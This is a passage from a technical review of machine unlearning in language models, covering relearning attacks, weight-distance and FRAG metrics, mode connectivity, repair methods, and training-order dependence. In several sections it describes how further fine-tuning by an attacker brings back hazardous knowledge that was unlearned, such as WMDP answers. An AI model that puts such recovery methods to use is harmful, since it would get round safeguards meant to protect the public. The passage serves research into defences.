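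They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to forget WMDP questions in three portions. Training on the last portion raised accuracy on the first to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26% after layered RMU, which is about what guessing gives. By Deeb and Roger's test, the layered model had lost the first portion. But a different form of further training raised its accuracy to 36%. Unless that training supplied some of the answers, the model still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

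Deeb and Roger expect that their test might not bring facts back if a method hid each one in a different part of the network, even though the model would still hold them all. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because some methods are designed to make further training difficult. When Deeb and Roger tried one of these methods, the answers returned once they had searched widely enough for training settings that worked. If independent facts return, that is therefore good evidence that the model held them, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence that they are gone.

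The test also needs several forgotten facts. If Marlowe's birthplace were the only one, there would be nothing independent left to train on.

### Other explanations for a fast return

If a model is retrained on some facts and then recovers the answers to questions about independent ones, it still had that knowledge, even if the retraining only restored the format of its answers. Practice with multiple-choice questions can make a model better at choosing among four options, but it can't supply the year in which Juan Carlos became king. Format is a more serious problem for tests of how fast a model relearns, because familiarity with a question's form could make its answer quicker to learn.

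Zhou tested this with invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some models trained on the fact itself, and others trained on the same name and answer in separate sentences. A third group learned a wrong element for Myrorak, which gave them equal practice at answering the question. All the models then trained on about 3,000 other facts, until those that had learned the right answer had lost most of their advantage.

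When Zhou trained all the models on the right answer, those that had learned it before needed about 0.7 fewer steps than those that had seen the name and answer separately, or about 18% of the four steps that a completely new fact took. The models with the wrong answer had no advantage, so the benefit seems to come from the specific link between name and answer. However, the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and cancelled some benefit from practice. Zhou also used a single small model, which had forgotten only partly and through ordinary training rather than unlearning.

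General skill is harder to rule out as an explanation for fast relearning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German, then switched them to French until their German was barely better than guessing. When training on German resumed, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had trained only on French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had trained on English before French, so a general benefit of learning two languages would not explain the faster relearning.

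The advantage depended mostly on the earliest layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes one speech sound from another. The models had evidently kept something specific to German, but it probably had more to do with how the language sounds than with its words. A model can therefore relearn a broad skill much faster even if it has kept only a small and fairly basic part of it.

A model can also infer a deleted fact from related ones. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studied this in knowledge-graph embeddings rather than language models. These embeddings store a list of numbers for each person, place and relation, and the numbers are used to score statements such as "Marlowe was born in Ghent". After deleting some facts, Fazel and colleagues continued training on others. Even a retrained model began to rank the deleted facts higher, because the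 remaining facts made them likely.

They therefore count only the part of the unlearned model's rise that exceeds the retrained model's. If the unlearned model rises by 30 points and the retrained model by 10, they count 20 points as failed unlearning. On one dataset, a method called GraphDPO at first ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did. Further training then reversed about as much as the method had removed, even after subtracting the retrained model's own rise. To delete a fact about someone, GraphDPO had changed the numbers representing that person, which made the person's other facts fit badly. Training on those other facts moved the numbers back.

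Subtracting the retrained model's rise makes no difference for TOFU's invented authors, because that model regained nothing. The correction could be large for real people, whose pages mention their relatives, schools and home towns. It is right to subtract if Marlowe only wants her own pages deleted. If she wants the model to stop naming Ghent, the unlearned model's whole rise counts, including anything it inferred from pages about her family.

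## How far the weights should move

When a developer removes Edda Marlowe's birthplace from a model, the weights move some distance from their original values. Researchers usually measure the straight-line distance by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In a model with a billion weights, moving every weight by 0.0001 gives a distance of about 3.

A small move from the original weights seems the safest way to preserve what the developer wants to keep, but further training may easily reverse it and bring back the forgotten answers. The right distance also depends on whether unlearning means restoration or only adaptation. If it means restoration, a good unlearned model's weights should be close to those of a retrained model, whereas if adaptation is enough, they could be anywhere, as long as the model passes the tests.

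### The case for a large move

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that unlearned models resist relearning better when their weights have moved farther. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain. In one experiment, they had a network unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to about 50%, the same as for a network retrained without them. They then trained both networks on only the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The unlearned network's accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at 50%.

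With typical pictures, which a network can recognise without having trained on them, the two networks behaved alike.

Among many unlearning methods, too, those that resisted best had moved the weights farthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to push the weights away, and these held up much better than the existing ones. This makes the link more than a correlation, though pushing the weights away also changes which weights move and in what direction.

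*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a more drastic method, which repeatedly mixes the model's weights with random ones like those a network has before training. With enough repetitions and nothing to counteract them, the model would become an untrained network and forget everything, including Ghent, so moving the weights far can't be the only goal.

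### Which weights move

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distance Is Not Enough* that how far a model's weights move can fail to predict its resistance to relearning. They added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until the model was at a distance of 404 from the original, close to the 443 of a model they had unlearned by deleting selected weights. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original, and further training on retained text didn't raise its score. It looked very resistant because its weights had moved far and its score didn't recover, but it had forgotten almost nothing that it could relearn.

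Large weight changes can also be misleading evidence of forgetting, because they can break the model. In one experiment that deleted the largest 3% of MLP weights in a smaller model, no forgotten answers returned after training on retained text, but the model's usefulness score was zero.

Their alternative compares the change in each weight with what that weight does. Take a weight $W_{ij}$ that carries a signal from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical strength of that input on forget-set and retained text. The weight's importance for each kind of text is

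$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $D$ lists the squared change in every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists are in exact proportion and 0 when they have no overlap.

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input of strength 3 on forget-set text and 1 on retained text, and the second has inputs of strength 1 and 3. Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.99 − 0.11 = 0.88. Changing both equally gives a gap of zero, however large the change, because the cosine ignores size. Adding random noise is roughly like changing both equally. The noisy Qwen model scored 0.004, and the one with selected weights deleted scored 0.092.

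This gap plausibly predicts relearning, because the gradient for a weight in this kind of layer is proportional to its input. If an input is zero on retained text, training on that text can't move the weights attached to the input, so the changes unlearning made to them remain. The argument is weaker if an attacker has some of the forget set, since that text makes the input active again.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested the prediction under the harder condition, training on the forget and retain sets together. They used 30 usable models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, that had unlearned authors from TOFU. The rank correlation between score and relearning was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning. Without the models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Among the remaining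 3-billion-parameter models, greater distance went with slightly more relearning. They acknowledge that FRAG mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that adjust nearly all of them, and is much worse at ranking the second group.

Other work also suggests that where a change occurs matters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models with nearly the same accuracy on forgotten facts and similar performance on ordinary text. Relearning restored less of the forgotten knowledge when unlearning had also changed the minor components of the activations, the directions along which they vary little. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and Gemma 2B until a small classifier could no longer tell from each model's activations whether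 a continuation was toxic. The changes reached deep into the network but were concentrated on neurons that encode toxicity, and the models resisted relearning better than those treated with NPO or RMU.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the opposite relation. Across 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those whose internal handling of the forgotten subject had changed more tended to regain more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Some versions had barely unlearned anything and so had little to regain, which probably explains part of the correlation. But RMU had changed the model's handling of the subject a great deal, and the model still regained 27 points of accuracy.

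### How far away the retrained model is

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also measured how far a retrained model lies from the original. These are their results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama after it unlearned 20 authors. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. If it must be given the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, the strength is 0.6.

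| Model | Distance from original | Extraction strength | After relearning | Usefulness before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Selective pruning | 120 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Selective pruning and forget-retain pruning both set a small share of the MLP weights to zero. Selective pruning is an older method. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues propose forget-retain pruning, which picks weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

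The retrained model resisted relearning best and remained the most useful, although its weights moved a distance of only 3.3. Forget-retain pruning moved the weights more than thirty times as far and did worse on both measures. So resistance doesn't require a large move, at least if the developer knows which direction to move the weights. RMU moved them in a different direction. It matched the retrained model before relearning, but relearning brought back most of the answers.

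A distance of 3.3 is not a suitable target for other models, because TOFU's original and retrained models differ only in a short final stage of training. Two models trained from different random starting weights would probably be much farther apart.

Pruning also achieved less than the table suggests. After ten passes through the forget and retain sets instead of one, extraction strength rose to 0.75 for a model treated with forget-retain pruning, compared with 0.37 for the retrained model. The pruned model was still well ahead, which is evidence that it had kept some of what it was meant to forget. It had also lost about a third of its usefulness.

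### Between the original and the unlearned model

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked at what lies along the way. They mixed the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ in varying proportions:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u$$

The mixture is the original model at $t=0$ and the unlearned one at $t=1$. At $t=0.5$, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models. They tested these mixtures for models unlearned on the MUSE benchmark's news articles and books.

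The model behaved almost like the original along much of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. Word-for-word copying faded first, while the model could still answer questions about the text. On TOFU, overlap with the wording of forgotten answers also fell before forget quality improved. Cheng and Amiri call this "first suppress, then unlearn".

A single gradual process could produce that order, so there need not be two separate ones. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99. It then reproduces the whole passage 61% of the time. If the probability of each token falls to 0.95, it does so only 8% of the time, but a one-token answer such as "Ghent" drops only from 99% to 95%. The line also isn't the path that training took, so it doesn't show what happened first during unlearning. Still, a developer who ends unlearning as soon as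 the model stops copying has probably not gone far enough to remove the facts.

Cheng and Amiri also asked whether two unlearned models are mode-connected, meaning that a path through the space of weights joins them without passing through models that forget or retain worse than the two at the ends. When they ran NPO twice on MUSE with different random seeds, they found a curved path along which every model forgot and retained about equally well. A continuous range of weights would therefore count as unlearned, at least by these tests.

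The models on such a path can still differ in other ways. Along the path between two RMU models for the news articles, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, but MUSE's privacy score varied between about −100 and +100, where zero is the retrained model's value. Whether many adaptations are acceptable therefore depends on how many tests they have to pass. Any model on the path would do if only question answering mattered, but anyone worried about membership inference would have to choose carefully among them.

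Most methods hit a barrier on the straight line between the weights of an unlearned TOFU model and those of a retrained one, and only NPO gave a smooth path. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most methods work through different internal mechanisms than retraining. A barrier alone is weak evidence for that, because a barrier can also separate models that behave identically but order their hidden units differently.

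Barriers don't seem to predict relearning well in language models either. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that barriers on the line between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning in image classifiers. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tried this on TOFU, 42 of 46 models had no barrier, so barrier height couldn't be used to rank most of them.

### Undoing part of the change

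If some of the change made during unlearning doesn't contribute to forgetting, a developer should be able to undo it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, call this part recoverable drift. For each of several unlearning methods, they saved copies of a model at different points in the process. They repaired each copy by training it to match the original's predictions on unrelated text, while holding it to a fixed standard of forgetting. In general, the repaired copies' activations moved back towards the original's and forgetting stayed about as strong as before, but how much ability the copies regained varied by method.

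They built their own unlearning method around this. It looks for the model that solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_u(\theta)\le b_u\ \text{ for every fact } u$$

The first part is the average difference between the original model's predictions $\pi_0$ and the new model's predictions $\pi_\theta$ on unrelated text $s$, which is zero if they agree. $S_u$ compares the forgotten answer's average log-probability per token after a question about the fact with its average after a matched question that doesn't ask for it. The threshold $b_u$ requires the answer's advantage after the question about the fact to fall by at least a factor of two per token.

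That cuts the advantage by a factor of about a thousand for a ten-token answer, but it is a weak requirement for a one-token answer. If "Ghent" has a probability of 0.8 after the question about Marlowe's birthplace and 0.1 after the matched question, reducing the 0.8 to 0.4 would be enough.

The method first makes a targeted change to a few middle layers that meets the thresholds, then moves the model's predictions back towards the original's without breaking them. Results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WMDP show what each part contributes:

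| Version | Hazardous questions correct | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 68.4% |
| Targeted change only | 29.2% | 57.9% |
| Change, then repair within the thresholds | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| Change, then repair without the thresholds | 44.6% | 64.8% |

The targeted change lowered general knowledge by 10.5 points. The repair restored 5.9 of them without reversing any of the forgetting, so more than half of the damage was incidental. Dropping the thresholds recovered only one more point and also restored about half of the hazardous knowledge. A developer who tries to repair a model with ordinary training may therefore undo the unlearning without noticing.

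At least in this case, changing the weights too much and then partly reversing the change worked better than making only the smallest change from the start. When Chen, Gong and colleagues left out the targeted change and relied on the second stage alone, the model ended up worse on both counts, at 34.3% and 60.3%.

The repaired model also resisted relearning fairly well. After 32 steps of training on harmless text, its forgetting score was 70%, compared with 48% for a model repaired without the thresholds and 62% for RMU. These figures don't show whether the knowledge had been removed. The thresholds apply to a chosen set of questions, and Chen, Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the same facts may still be retrievable in other ways.

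### Learning something new afterwards

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a defence against relearning could look strong only because the model has become bad at learning in general. They therefore measured both how much of the forgotten material came back after unlearning and how well the model then learned a new task, such as sorting news stories by topic.

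Even ordinary unlearning made the model somewhat worse at learning. After Llama 3.2 3B had forgotten two TOFU authors, training on the news task brought its accuracy to between 79.7% and 83.5%, depending on the method. The original model reached 86.7%.

Many defences train the model so that the forgotten answers don't return even after some simulated relearning. To protect other abilities, a developer might also require the model's predictions on retained text to be the same after the simulated relearning as before. Li, Tao and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. If the simulated relearning raises the probability of a correct retained answer from 0.6 to 0.7, the requirement pulls it back to 0.6, which trains the model to resist useful learning.

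Their update-matched unlearning changes what the model has to stay close to:

1. They take a copy of the model they are defending, which at first is simply the unlearned model. They train the copy on some forgotten answers and record the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta$.
2. They add $\Delta$ both to the model they are defending and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model, which serves as the reference.
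3. They train the defended model so that, with $\Delta$ added, it still withholds the forgotten answers but matches the updated reference on retained text.
4. They repeat this with new recorded changes, and finally choose the saved version that learns best in short trials on a new task.

In the example, the reference has also moved to 0.7, so nothing pulls the defended model back.

The following results are for Llama 3.2 3B, with gradient ascent plus a retain term as the starting point. The middle column shows the overlap with forgotten answers, out of 100, after an attacker retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set. Before this retraining, the overlap was between 18 and 20 for all three unlearned models.

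| Model | Forgotten answers after relearning | News task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Defence with the old reference | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Defence with the matched reference | 25.0 | 85.2% |

The two defences resisted relearning about equally well, but only the matched reference improved learning. Giving the reference more weight increased the contrast. Overlap after relearning fell to 9.7 with the old reference and 11.3 with the matched one, while accuracy on the news task was 74.4% and 84.6% respectively. A test of relearning alone would have slightly favoured the old reference, even though the model trained with it was ten points less accurate on the news task.

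Li, Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three unlearning methods, two models and two benchmarks, one of which covers real people the models had learned about in pretraining. Across these twelve settings, their method lowered the return of forgotten answers by 28.8 points on average when the attacker had a tenth of the forget set, and by 9.9 points after training on harmless instructions. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. They had used news stories to choose which version to keep, but the gains also appeared on three tasks they had not used to make that choice.

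The defence didn't always work. With RMU on TOFU, the overlap after relearning was still 52.3, down from 88.0. The main results also don't include a retrained model for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of what returned had never been unlearned and how much any model could have learned from the attacker's examples.

Repeated requests to forget may cause a different kind of stiffness. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers gradually lose the ability to forget. When they asked a network to forget a series of random 1% portions of its training data, its accuracy on the last portion was about 33% higher than if that had been the only request. In another test, with each request covering a whole class, two methods kept forgetting new classes, but the networks began to recognise some earlier ones again.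 The weights changed less as these failures set in.

Shi and colleagues explain this with a linear model. If each request stretches the weights along a shared direction by a factor of $1+\rho$, then $n$ requests stretch them by $(1+\rho)^n$. With $\rho=0.05$, sixty requests would give a factor of almost 19. To keep the weights stable, updates must either be smaller along that direction, so that new requests fail, or reverse some earlier changes, so that old material returns. The proof covers real networks only while they behave almost linearly.

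Higher accuracy on randomly chosen pictures isn't necessarily a failure, because a retrained network would recognise many of them too. The return of whole classes is harder to explain this way. The same may not happen in language models, but a company that receives deletion requests every week would want to know whether it does.

These experiments support adaptation more than restoration, with some conditions. The changes to the weights seem to need to reach what the forgotten material depends on, and they have to continue past the point where the model merely stops copying. Much of the other change is incidental, including some of the loss of general knowledge and probably most of the distance that pruning moves the weights. But none of the adaptations tested matched the retrained TOFU model on forgetting, usefulness and resistance at once.

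If people will go on training a model after unlearning, it should ideally still be able to learn new tasks, since a retrained model could. Whether it should be able to learn the forgotten fact again is less clear. Siddiqui and colleagues ask only that an unlearned model regain no more than a retrained model would learn from the same training. That standard suits Marlowe, because if she later publishes a memoir about her childhood in Ghent, there is no reason the model should find it harder to learn than any other book. A developer who has removed instructions for a weapon needs more, because an attacker could teach them to a retrained model too. This developer's model must also resist learning that subject, which is a separate safeguard from forgetting.

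## Whether staged training leaves a single target to aim at

After pretraining, developers train language models in shorter stages that teach them to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or work through mathematics problems. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one left, so two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up different.

The one-weight model from earlier, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to each example, ends at 7 after training on 12 and then 8, but at 8 after training on 8 and then 12. Retraining without the 12 gives a weight of 4 in both cases, so to match it, the first model's weight has to move by 3 and the second's by 4.

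Yu and colleagues argue from this dependence on order that no method can always match the retrained model's behaviour if it uses only the forget set's gradients and has no information about the order of the stages.

### The proof

The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The model has more weights than training examples. Each stage uses ridge regression, which fits the stage's data while penalising movement away from the previous weights:

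$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the correct outputs, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The one-weight model follows this rule with $\mu=1$. The argument compares a model that trained on dataset A and then B with one that trained on B and then A:

1. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two models differ with probability 1, and part of the difference affects their predictions on the forget set.
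2. Gradient ascent on the $k$ forget-set examples, with inputs $X_U$, outputs $y_U$ and step size $\eta$, changes each model by $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta-y_U)$ per step.
3. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y_U$, since both models receive the same examples. The difference $\Delta_t$ between their weights after $t$ steps is therefore

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$$

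4. In directions that no forget-set example uses, $M$ is zero and the difference stays the same. In the directions the examples do use, it grows exponentially.
5. If both models' predictions were within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of one retrained model's, their average squared distance from each other could be at most $4\varepsilon$. The growth eventually exceeds any such limit, provided the test inputs involve the growing directions. At least one of the models then fails.

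In the one-weight model, a step size of 0.05 gives a growth factor of 1.1. This is what happens when gradient ascent tries to remove the 12:

| Step | Trained on 12, then 8 | Trained on 8, then 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | −575 | −458 | 117 |

Both models pass close to the retrained weight of 4, one after five steps and the other after seven, so a developer who didn't know the order wouldn't know when to stop. With many weights the problem is worse, because the model may never pass near the target.

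### Four orders of the same data

Yu and colleagues then tested Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, the invented authors from TOFU, worked mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests, which were the forget set. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. After this training, they applied gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities.

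They scored forgetting by how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell, counting 20 paraphrases as well as the original wording. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama under gradient ascent, the score was 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training and 2.9 when they had come last. In natural logarithms, a fall of 14.9 divides a probability by about three million, and a fall of 2.9 by about 18.

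The side effects also depended on the order, with the loss of accuracy on mathematics problems differing by more than 20%. Some pairs of Llama models gave nearly identical predictions on both the forget set and retained questions before unlearning, but diverged within a few unlearning steps. A developer could not have predicted the difference by testing those outputs beforehand.

Training order also affected whether unlearning one wording suppressed another. In a smaller experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama learned three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. Gradient ascent then targeted one of the compliant wordings. It suppressed the target in all six possible orders, but the other compliant wording also became unlikely only in the two orders where the model had learned the target first.

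### Why recent learning is slower to remove

Unlearning was slowest when the forget set came last in training, in every combination of model and method except one. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. Slower unlearning often did less damage to other abilities, but at a high learning rate one Qwen model was both the slowest to forget and the most damaged.

One likely cause is that a model has usually just fitted its latest data very well. Gradient ascent lowers an answer's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability, so it barely moves an answer whose probability is close to 1. If a single score decides between two answers, lowering a probability from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about ten times as many small steps as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5. For data learned earlier, later training on other data may have already lowered the probability somewhat, so unlearning would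 take fewer steps.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that in the extreme case, where a model fits all its training data perfectly, the loss gradients are zero and gradient ascent leaves the weights unchanged. But this can't fully explain the recency effect, because models with nearly the same initial probabilities also forgot at different speeds.

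The recency effect seems to conflict with Deeb and Roger's finding that some methods removed recently added birth years but not facts from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, suggests that fine-tuned facts might be easier to remove because they are often isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge. Both findings can be right, because Yu and colleagues measured how much a model forgot in a fixed number of steps, while Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts came back afterwards. All four of Yu and colleagues' stages were also recent compared with pretraining.

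In the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, models learn the unwanted material in a final stage of training, so the benchmarks test only the position in which Yu and colleagues found forgetting slowest. A method's ranking on these benchmarks may not hold for material learned in the middle of training. Yu and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to compare methods without considering the order of training.

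### What the result excludes

The theorem covers gradient ascent on a linear model with squared error. For NPO and SimNPO, and for language models in general, the evidence is experimental. Everything Yu and colleagues tested was local unlearning, so the result leaves several kinds of method untouched:

- Methods that also train on retained data, which include most of those in practical use. Yu and colleagues object that the amount of retained data needed tends to grow with the variety of the training data.
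- Methods that start from a saved checkpoint, such as MSA, since a checkpoint carries information about the model's history.
- Methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA.
- Retraining itself, along with any method that knows the order of the stages and adjusts for it.

The title of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, is therefore broader than the result. They make a good case that no method can work on every finished model using little compute and only the unwanted data.

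### From linear models to language models

The exponential growth in the proof depends on squared error, whose gradient grows as a prediction moves further from the answer. Language models use the logarithm of a probability, whose gradient with respect to the model's scores levels off. In the example with a single score, a small initial difference between two models can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the answer's starting probability. If $p$ is 0.9, the difference can grow at most tenfold. Differences between real networks could grow more than this because the features in their many layers change during unlearning, but the theorem doesn't show that they must.

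The experiments are better evidence that order matters in language models, but they also have limits. Yu and colleagues adjusted only small sets of added weights, and they varied the order of fine-tuning stages, not anything in pretraining. When they repeated the main experiment on one Qwen model with four random seeds, models trained in the same order started close together and drifted apart during unlearning, so the unlearning methods also magnified differences unrelated to stage order.

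### The method or the target

Much of the divergence comes from gradient ascent itself, which has no stopping point and so moves any model away from a fixed target. In the table above, a developer with only one of the two models would still find its weight hundreds of units from the retrained weight after 50 steps.

The main experiment also had a single target. The other three datasets always came in the same order, so removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in all four cases. Apart from randomness, the four models should have behaved alike after unlearning, but they didn't.

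Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found similar failures without staged training, in methods that combine gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In a simplified logistic regression, these methods can converge to a model that is farther from the retrained model than the original was.

Suppose 190 of 1,000 examples share a feature, and a forget set of 100 examples contains ten of them. The feature then appears in 19% of all the data and 20% of the retain set, so retraining on the retain set should raise its weight slightly. With a modest penalty on large weights (0.1 in their formula), retraining raises the weight from 0.829 to 0.853. The combined method instead treats the ten forgotten examples as evidence against the feature and lowers its weight to 0.567, which is much further from the retrained weight than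 the original was.

They also compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. On most forget sets, gradient ascent either hardly changed the classifiers or broke them, whether or not it was combined with training on retained data. Training on retained data is therefore not enough if the method still moves the model in the wrong direction.

Other updates make differences shrink. If each step multiplied the difference between two models by 0.9 instead of 1.1, only about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 steps. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of deletion requests affects a model when updates contract in this way. They proved that the influence of early requests fades as later ones follow. In experiments with image classifiers, stronger contraction made the final model depend more on the latest requests. Path dependence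 therefore depends on the update rule as much as on the training history. But contraction only brings models closer together, and they could all converge on the wrong weights.

The target can still be ambiguous when the order of the retained stages varies. Suppose the one-weight model trained on 12, 8 and 4, and somebody withdraws the 12. Training on 8 and then 4 gives a weight of 4, while training on 4 and then 8 gives 5. Both results fit the description "the model trained without the 12", so that description doesn't identify a single target.

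### Information that the finished model lacks

Even a definite target may be impossible to work out from the finished model. Suppose the one-weight model ends at 7 and has to forget the 12. If it trained on 12 and then 8, the retrained weight is 4. If it trained on 4 and then 12, the retrained weight is 2. A method that receives only the final weight and the 12 has the same information in both cases, so it can't return the right answer to both. Here, knowing the order would be enough to determine the retrained weight.

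Knowing the order of training doesn't always help. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits for any method that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not it uses gradients, and the argument doesn't depend on staged training. One of its examples is a ridge regression that learns one weight for each category from labels of +1 and −1. With a penalty of 1, the weight is the sum of the category's labels divided by one more than their number. A category with one label of each kind has a weight of 0, and so does a category with three of each. Deleting a +1 should change the weight to −0.5 in the first case and about −0.17 in the second, but nothing in the trained model distinguishes the two cases.

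A model can avoid this problem by storing more information about its training data. In another of their examples, a model learns a boundary by storing only the leftmost positive example. If that example is deleted, the correct boundary is the next positive example, which the model hasn't stored. With 1,024 possible positions per training example, the ordinary model in their construction stores 10 bits about its data, while a model that supports exact deletion of up to 100 examples must store at least 1,000 bits.

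A model designed to forget on request may therefore have to remember more of its training data than an ordinary one, which is a problem if the request was about privacy. Language models already memorise a good deal of their training data, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use this memorised data. They also say that their bounds apply to matching a retrained model and don't rule out weaker kinds of forgetting.

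### Naming the order

A simple way to resolve the ambiguity about retained stages is to make their order part of the definition. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) does this for models that learn a series of tasks. Its target is the model that the same training procedure would produce from the remaining tasks in their original order. With random noise added to both models, the unlearned model must meet the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ standard against that target.

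They prove that two kinds of method can meet this standard, under assumptions about the loss that would be hard to check for a large language model. One relies on later tasks weakening the influence of earlier ones. In the one-weight model, each new example halves what remains of the 12's influence, so after ten more examples only about a thousandth is left, and a little noise can hide it. This method needs almost no storage, but a recent task's influence has hardly faded, and hiding it may take enough noise to damage the model badly. The other uses the curvature of the loss, as Suriyakumar and Wilson's algorithm does. It gets much closer to the retrained weights but needs more storage.

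Specifying the order of training stages still doesn't determine a single set of weights, because training is random. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models. For each, they built a reference model by repeating the same training sequence without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt the reference, the log-probability of a fact shifted by at most 0.93 in nine cases out of ten, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the most variable family of models, the corresponding shift was 2.92. They don't count differences within this range as evidence of failed unlearning, which is a sensible way to set a tolerance.

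Their results also suggest that information about a model's history is useful. On the wordings used in training, methods that used the weights from before the model learned the facts ended about twice as close to the reference as gradient ascent and NPO did, even though those two also trained on retained data. But closeness on those wordings was a poor guide to forgetting, because many of the models that looked adequate still gave the forgotten facts a higher probability in new paraphrases than a model that had never learned them would.

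Someone who downloads a model may not know its training order, but may be able to recover some of it from the weights. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in six stages. Its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. The direction from the fifth stage's average to the sixth's also put the first four stages in the right order. An outsider might therefore be able to add two short stages to a model and use them to find the order of the earlier ones. Nobody has yet built an unlearning method on this.

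Block and colleagues propose a target that doesn't depend on the order of training. When many sets of weights fit the retained data perfectly, they choose the simplest, for instance the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the retained data require two weights to add up to 2, and the forget set required the first to exceed the second by 2. The original model's weights are 2 and 0, which still fit the retained data perfectly, but the target is 1 and 1 because those weights have a smaller sum of squares. This gives a single target for every training history, but it may be a model that no real sequence of training stages would have produced, because it is defined by a chosen rule rather than by what would have happened without the data.

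For a request like Edda Marlowe's, naming the order of the training stages is closer to what she is asking for. The target is the range of models that the same stages, in the same order, would have produced without her pages. The developer knows that order and can write it down in a few lines. Reaching that range will probably also require a checkpoint, some retained text or records from training, because the finished weights and Marlowe's pages may not be enough to determine where it lies.

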